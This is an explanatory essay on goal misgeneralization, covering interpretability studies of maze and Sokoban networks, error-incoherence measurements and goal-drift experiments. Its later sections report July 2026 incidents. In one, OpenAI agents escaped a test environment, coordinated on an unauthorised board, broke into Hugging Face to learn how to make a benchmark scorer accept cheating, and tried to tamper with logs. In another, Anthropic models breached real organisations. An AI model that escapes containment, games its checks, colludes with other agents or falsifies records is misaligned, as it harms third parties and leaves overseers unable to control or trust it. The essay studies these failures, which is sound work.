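Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022. It holds that people and trained networks have many drives, called shards, each active only in some situations, rather than one stored goal or a collection of reflexes. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, explains how a shard forms. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a shard that influences later decisions in similar situations.

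The theory describes training a network in much the same way. Reward strengthens the circuits that produced an action, so similar inputs are more likely to trigger them again. According to the LessWrong entry *shard theory*, the shards in a large network can be quite intelligent, and it may make sense to model them as negotiating with one another. The theory therefore differs from Grace's reflex machine, because a shard that can plan may stay competent in a situation that no reflex covers.

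In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) asked Pope whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the second case, behaviour after a shift would depend on which desires the new situation activates. The same system might pursue the intended goal in one situation and a proxy in another, and it might dither when two desires conflict.

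A theory this flexible can explain almost any behaviour after it happens. To test it, researchers have to say in advance which features of a situation will trigger which drive.

### Between the cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, attempted this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied one of the maze-running networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere, and the team kept the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some point.

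The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In most of the others it headed for the corner, though it sometimes reached neither. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, and the path from the dividing point to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

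Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. As evidence, they point out that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects its behavior even when the number of steps is the same. The network sees the whole maze at once, so if it were seeking the cheese efficiently, only the number of steps would matter. A drive triggered by nearby cheese would explain the effect of straight-line distance.

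The evidence that straight-line distance from the dividing point matters is thin. Leaving it out lowers prediction accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. The team also repeated the analysis on 13 networks with different training regions. This distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in a fourth. The number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner had the expected effect in all 13.

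Predictable choices don't rule out a single goal either, because an agent that valued both cheese and corners, and weighed each against how far away it was, would also choose according to distance. In the scoring Brown and Young used for their maze agents, the chance that an agent picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Suppose one drive adds 1 point for anything red and another adds 2 points for any cross. The agent then picks a blue cross over a red ring 73 per cent of the time. The two drives produce one consistent ranking, so nobody could tell from the choices alone how many drives there were. Brown and Young did not look for their scores inside the networks.

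### Changing one number

Mini and colleagues examined the maze network's internal computation. About halfway through the network, this computation consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

To check what these channels do, the researchers recorded the channels' activations in one maze and substituted them into the network's computation in another. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. On a finer measure, the average change in the probabilities of all moves across 30 mazes, the difference was smaller, at 1.26 against 0.88 per cent. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures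 were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The original 11 channels therefore influence behaviour partly through the cheese's position and partly through something else.

Then the team set one number in one of them, channel 55, to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. It had never been trained to do this, but it could use its route-finding ability to reach the new destination.

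The edits gave the researchers only partial control over where the agent went. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking each correct step along the direct path to a chosen square, which makes long and short paths comparable. Over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about once in 78 attempts. Results varied widely, and squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to steer to. Placing cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

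The edit may also have changed something other than a goal. Channel 55 could record where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a drive. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic properties of goal representations from the semantic ones, roughly their form from their meaning. Here the form is clearly a grid with a bright spot, but the meaning could be "the cheese is here" or "go here", and either would make the network move to the spot.

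Two results favour the interpretation that the edit changed the network's belief about where the cheese was. The edited network sometimes ignored the false cheese, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The team also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted this vector, the network often behaved as if the cheese were hidden.

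Steering is also easy to over-interpret because a system that follows a fixed rule can be steered too. Moving a lamp on a beach redirects a turtle hatchling, but this doesn't show that the hatchling has a unified goal. Editing channel 55 is similar, except that the change happens inside the network. It shows only that some part of the network responds to a position by directing movement there.

Other edits better fit the theory that the network has several drives. Adding a vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, and when the team also subtracted the cheese vector, both edits had their effects at once. However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner. The vectors therefore don't simply control the strength of two drives.

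Moving the cheese was itself a distribution shift, and the prediction of mixed behaviour held under it. Networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in the two-by-two block around it, didn't pursue cheese elsewhere, so training diversity affected the mixture. The study did not change how walls or cheese looked, so it doesn't show whether such changes would make the drives and the ability to find a route fail together.

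The CoinRun agent, whose actions and value estimates pointed to different places, is another reason not to expect one goal in one location.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models provide the best evidence that a skill can consist of many small rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with about 8 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

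The team replaced parts of a model's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. This isolated a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the smaller Llama model's performance on arithmetic. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough. A neuron here is a single number the network computes, which raises or lowers the chances of particular answers.

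Most of these neurons followed rules that people can recognise. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to numbers with a certain digit or a certain remainder after division. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

Several rules together can give the answer even when no single rule does. In the example, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results that end in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 then picks out 158, the correct answer.

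To test whether the rules matter, the team switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 per cent from an initial 95 per cent on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, these rules appeared early and accumulated gradually. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, which resembles the way early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents.

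Such a skill would probably fail on much larger numbers, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180 would not help with a sum in the millions. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this. They used only numbers from 0 to 300 and kept only problems whose answer the model treats as a single unit of text. Larger numbers would also change the form of the input, since the models split them into pieces.

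Finding narrow rules is a weak basis for predicting collapse, even within this study. The same kind of mechanism explained both models' arithmetic, but Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right and Pythia got 30 per cent. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

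Rules can also overlap, so when one is lost, others still favour the same answer. Together, they can cover a whole domain. Nikankin and colleagues mention parallel work on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, also using many heuristics. They think heuristics suffice for that task but doubt that any heuristic covers all of arithmetic. As with the game agents, how well the rules hold up depends largely on which cues a shift disturbs.

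The study also addresses only the half of the question about skills. Completing a sum takes a skill, but it involves no goal that the model could keep or lose independently of that skill.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so a player who doesn't plan ahead soon makes the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues published a network design that plays it well, even though it learns by trial and error without a built-in model of how the game works.

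Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. A second probe did the same for the player's path. Both far outperformed probes trained only on the board. On the board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares, and the routes improved when the network had to wait five steps before moving.

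The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network's activations so that they represented a plan to take the long one. In levels that tested the player's path, the network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of a similar size led to the long route in 28 to 34 per cent. In levels that tested the route of a box, the targeted edits worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases and the random edits in 4 to 32 per cent.

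*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a network of the same design on difficult levels, where edits had much less effect. The accuracy column gives an F1 score out of 100, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The next column gives the share of edits that changed the network's move as intended. In the best case, an edit counts as a success if any alternative direction worked without trapping the box.

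| What the probe reads | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which marked square comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The player's direction, which steered the network almost perfectly in the handmade levels, hardly steered it here. The two studies used different editing methods and counted success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that success at steering depends heavily on the setting. If the network stored "which square to fill next" as a separate target, one would expect strong control in the last row.

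Information about the next marked square may still exist in a form the probe couldn't read. In most cases the network formed a better plan once the researchers stopped forcing a bad one on it, so something kept it on course. The researchers also looked for a number representing how good each plan is and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare complete plans and choose the best.

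Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how the plans arise. Some channels store future moves, so a high value on a square means that a box there will go in the channel's direction. Small sets of weights, applied everywhere on the board, extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. Obstacles get negative values.

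Each of these steps is at least as narrow as the arithmetic rules. But because they apply on every square, they can build a route through a layout that was not in the network's training. The 2024 study tested this on larger boards. The network's final part accepts only boards of the training size, 10 by 10 including the outer walls, so the team replaced it with their probes. The remaining core could then solve much larger puzzles, including one of 13 by 17. Bush and colleagues also show the network planning in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, but only in individual examples.

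These results support the view that skills survive a shift, at least when the pieces look the same and only the size or layout changes. If training had led such a network to treat the wrong squares as its destinations, the same planning mechanism could presumably have found routes to them. None of the Sokoban studies tested this by training a network that pursued a proxy goal.

### A target outside the network

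A network that plays Sokoban can see the marked squares at every step, so it may not need to store a target. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point about a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. Its goal is cheese partly because the yellow things in its environment are cheese. Someone who read its internal state perfectly would still find only "yellow". To learn whether searching for yellow serves the intended goal, they would need to observe the mouse in an environment with yellow things that aren't cheese.

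Theoretical work gives a reason to expect that knowledge of the world can be reused for different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure that recovers how an environment works from an agent's goal and policy, if the policy never falls too far short of the best one. Like the theorem by Richens and Everitt, this result links strong performance to knowledge of the environment. However, the procedure examines only the policy, so it doesn't show where the network stores that knowledge or that the goal is stored separately.

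The evidence is more limited for language models that act over many steps. In the study by Arghal and colleagues, the target was always in the model's input text, much as the marked squares are always visible to a Sokoban player.

A more direct test would use a network like the maze runner, whose cheese-tracking channels researchers have already found. Researchers could gradually change the image's colours and record when those channels stop marking the cheese and when the network stops finding its way around walls. If the network is a bundle of reflexes, both should fail at about the same point, but if it stores its goal separately, either could fail first. None of these studies ran that test.

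## How language models fail on long and unfamiliar tasks

Language models can also apply a rule from familiar cases to a situation it doesn't fit. Shah and colleagues found a small example in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample conversations about simple sums, each with two unknowns, as in j + o − 6. In each conversation, the computer asked for both values before it answered. The prompt also told the model to give the result once it knew all the values.

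Gopher went on to handle sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a user asked for the value of 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" Once the user told it, it gave the right answer, 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, so the case meets their requirement that a system be capable of achieving the intended goal.

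Like CoinRun's training levels, the ten examples fitted two goals: all of them began with a question, which is consistent with both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first". Gopher hadn't simply copied their form, because then it would have asked two questions every time.

The mistake was harmless and comes from one prompt to one old model. Researchers can find out how language models usually fail by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether its mistakes are consistent.

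### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues did this on a large scale. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across several separately trained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the random choices it makes while writing an answer and, on some tasks, the sample questions in its prompt. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

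Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. An answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0). A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because it differs in two places.

| How the model answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
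|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40% of the time, B, C and D 20% each | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the model that is right 40 per cent of the time, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. It is wrong 60 per cent of the time, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The remaining 0.72 is variance.

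The model that is right 90 per cent of the time has the highest error-incoherence, even though its mistakes are all the same. A system that usually did its job but occasionally pursued one particular wrong goal might show this pattern. In general, a model that errs with probability e has an error-incoherence of 1 − e if it always picks the same wrong option, and 1 − 2e/3 if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. At an error rate of 10 per cent, these values are 0.90 and 0.93.

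When a model is usually right, the measure therefore hardly distinguishes errors in one direction from scattered errors. A high value means that the model doesn't make the same mistake on every attempt, but its mistakes may still go in the same direction.

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the questions with the largest errors count most. For most of their multiple-choice results, they use a formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives each option. They report the same pattern with the squared-error version.

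### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They date the research to summer 2025, so these models are now several generations old. No other team appears to have repeated the measurements on newer models.

The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In another test, SWE-bench Verified, a model works as an agent to repair faults in real software. Each repaired program goes through a set of automatic checks, and the error is the distance between its results and passing every check. The models attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

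Error-incoherence rose on all of these tasks as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, which the team calls its most robust finding. For example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, though the researchers picked that question because its answers varied so much.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that had shorter or longer reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. By contrast, asking for more reasoning through a model's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

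Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy general-knowledge questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

A model can improve while its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. This happens when bias² shrinks by a larger proportion than variance. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

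### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right target sooner than it learns to pursue a target reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, and trained networks to imitate it. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than language models have, and trained on about 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

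In the test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, basing each step on where its previous steps had led. As the networks got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence. Small networks often lost the correct path and then stopped making progress, which kept their variance low.

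This is weaker evidence about goals than it seems. During the test, the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a second run from the same point would have followed the same path. The variance therefore measures the spread across starting points, not inconsistency between repeated attempts. The optimiser's paths also all led to the same lowest point, so no proxy goal fitted the training data as well as the real one. The experiment shows how small errors in imitation build up over a long path, but it can't show which of two goals a network would adopt when both fit its training.

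### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions. They collected 320 attempts per question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance shrank as expected, but the bias stayed the same.

For the model that is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise answers B, averaging answers in groups of 32 would reduce the variance from 0.18 to 0.18/32, or about 0.006. Bias² would remain 0.02, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to about 0.22, even though the model would be just as likely to answer B. Error-incoherence therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

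### The dispute over what this shows

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. Critics accept most of the measurements but dispute this conclusion.

One objection is that consistent errors may come from inability rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path. A language model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question may share a common misconception. A fall in bias as models grow may therefore show only that they are becoming more able.

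Critics also object to comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Attempts that happen to run long would then spread over more answers, whichever model was reasoning. The results fit this explanation and the idea that long reasoning makes models inconsistent equally well. The experiment with the models' settings slightly favours the critics, because making the models reason longer didn't increase error-incoherence.

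Critics also asked why a model with almost no bias and somewhat more variance should reassure anyone. The researchers answered that such a model might still pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, but the goal would vary between copies and over time, which is better. That is true if the variance comes from many different mistakes, but not if the model rarely errs and always errs in the same direction.

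The two sides also disagreed about systems that behave well during tests and pursue another goal later. According to the researchers, such a system would count as having high bias, because it consistently produces an outcome its designers don't want. Critics replied that it would look friendly whenever anyone measured it. Both can be right, since bias shows up only in situations where the system's goal changes its behavior. On its training levels, for example, the CoinRun agent reaches the coin, so there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

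Yudkowsky and Soares predict that skills carry over to new situations better than good goals do. If so, a capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because its skills let it find the best route to that goal. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against the prediction, but weak evidence, because the benchmarks weren't designed to separate an intended goal from a proxy. A better test would repeat the measurements in situations that do separate them, like the CoinRun levels with a moved coin.

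The researchers revised both the paper and the blog post. They renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" to make clear that it covers only whether a model's errors agree across attempts, not how many errors the model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt agree. The revised post describes an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. The researchers conceded that they had written the original post hastily and overstated some of its implications.

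They kept the approach and expect measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems better than thought experiments do. But the trend they trust most, how bias and variance change with the length of reasoning, is the one for which the critics have a rival explanation.

### Agents that drift from their instructions

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Researchers study it within a single long run. An agent that drifts may keep all its skills.

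In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), language models managed a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. During the run, the agent read news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy clients, none of which told it to change its goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of money the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

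All four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

A harder version told the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then to return to that goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back, even when the profit phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens (units of text). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The models generally failed more by keeping the polluting stocks they already held than by buying more.

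To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores were well below those in the original test, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Gopher's unnecessary question could have a similar cause, since every example it had seen began with a question.

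### Drift that one model passes to another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The drift score is in effect the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, so a fully invested fund with a quarter of its money there scores 0.25. Over 30 rounds under pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

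The researchers then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to it.

In another test, the models took over a run that began with a long phase of buying low-emission stocks, and the goal then became profit. Most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. When the first phase lasted 32 rounds, the longest tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. The agents identified what to do but did only part of it, so this is neither a breakdown nor the competent pursuit of a single wrong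 goal.

Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, and stopped drifting once they did. A model's tendency to put its main instructions above a user's later request poorly predicted whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of this tendency but readily inherited drift, while some models that drifted less did very badly on the same test.

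Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the main instructions halfway through a run. The agents then followed either the old or the new goal almost perfectly and very rarely mixed the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, both without extended reasoning, consistently stayed with the old goal.

This result matters for the dispute over error-incoherence because an agent can be inconsistent between attempts and still steadily pursue a wrong goal within one. If an agent follows the wrong goal perfectly in half its runs, its error-incoherence is 0.5 by the formula 1 − e, although its behavior is not confused in any single run. A long attempt by one such agent may be enough to do damage.

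Both studies used artificial settings, with two opposed goals and constant pressure. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited run depended heavily on the setting. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), researchers gave programming agents a rule that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security. The agents drifted more readily in one direction than the other. The researchers identify the agents' own values, pressure from their surroundings and the growing length of the run as likely factors.

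Goal drift only loosely fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. As Shah and colleagues require, the agents kept their skills, and the same models could often follow the intended goal in other runs. But nobody knows what score the drifting behaviour would have received in training. Training to be helpful may reward an agent for giving weight to an unhappy client's email. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.

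### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one highly capable, unreleased research model and reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards. It describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

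An early explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass it. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, and behaving fairly cautiously.

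A later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, who works for the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

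Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents kept their technical skills, coordinated with one another, and acted toward an identifiable aim, which confused systems don't usually do.

The agents didn't all act alike, though. In the copy of the investigation on LessWrong, one agent judged another's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part. If each of the 1,200 agents counted as a separate attempt, and joining were the only possible error, the error-incoherence would be 1 − 700/1,200, or about 0.42. But the measure suits this case badly because it assumes that attempts are independent, and these agents read one another's messages. Their differences also didn't cancel out as they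 would in an average.

In a related case, Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. If a model was told to attack a practice target and the faulty setup led it to a real one, it may have pursued exactly the goal it was given, but in surroundings its designers hadn't intended.

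### Wrong goal or wrong reward

The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident resembles goal misgeneralization, because capable agents worked towards something their designers didn't want. Whether it meets the definition depends on what the agents' training had rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who checked their answers, but no better at answering correctly. The report classifies this as a misspecified goal, which is roughly its term for specification gaming.

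Hägele and colleagues similarly divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks. They worry that where it is large, it would come to dominate a capable model's errors, because better models reduce the other sources.

Several explanations fit the agents' behaviour:

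| Possible cause | How training would have scored the cheating | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training rewarded tricks that fooled a scorer | Well | Specification gaming |
| Training rewarded only honest solutions, but rarely or never offered a chance to cheat | Badly, had it occurred | Goal misgeneralization |
| The test's instructions asked for a result without making the limits clear | Training may not have been at fault | Faulty instructions |

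The effort the agents spent on the scorer suggests they were trying to get it to accept the result rather than to solve the task. But they could have learned that aim from a faulty reward, or as a proxy that had always gone together with honest success. Fortune quoted an early OpenAI statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This sounds more like agents following an instruction too literally, although that hardly explains the attempts to tamper with logs.

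The timing suggests that the behaviour came from training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that it emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. So the July test was probably not the first unfamiliar situation to bring the behaviour out. If training had already rewarded cheating, the behaviour could have appeared without a distribution shift.

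OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned changes to reinforcement learning among its remedies. These changes are consistent with a faulty reward, but a company might also make them after goal misgeneralization, for example by adding training situations in which cheating is possible but earns nothing. The report also argues that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but this doesn't help determine what the agents were pursuing.

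The independent investigation couldn't settle the matter either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, long after the behaviour first appeared. One reader of the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms of access.

The answer also matters for the dispute over error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues' prediction covers only goals that nobody trained into a model. The incident therefore falls outside the prediction if a faulty reward taught the agents to target the scorer, but it is a large counterexample if their rewards were sound.

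METR has since called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* (2026), investigators would examine whether the runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies address its cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

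## How much harm each kind of failure does

The usual argument for fearing wrong goals more than breakdowns is that an agent that keeps its skills can do more harm. Agents that had lost their skills, for example, could not have broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas a system that has lost its abilities risks only "accidents due to incompetence". A theorem about incomplete objectives supports the claim about arbitrarily bad states, but whether accidents are less dangerous depends on how bad they can get.

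### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A robot receives a fixed objective that includes only some of the features, and it keeps changing the world until it gets as close as possible to the objective's maximum.

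In their example, a company recommends content to users and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system an objective that includes only revenue and engagement.

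Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score on the objective rises throughout, while the total value peaks midway and ends lower than it started. The loss is small because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Because the limit uses squared values, pushing them below zero would use up room under the limit instead of freeing it.

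The loss has no limit if the trade stays possible however far it goes. Suppose there are only two features, revenue and well-being, which both start at 0. Revenue can rise to r only if well-being falls by r + r², and the reverse trade is equally steep. The total value is then

r − (r + r²) = −r²

Revenue of 3 lowers well-being by 12 units, for a total of −9. Revenue of 10 lowers it by 110, for a total of −100. But if well-being can't fall below −12, the total can't fall below −9.

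Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed objective that omits at least one feature people value eventually drives total value below any given level, under two conditions. Any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to bring total value that low.

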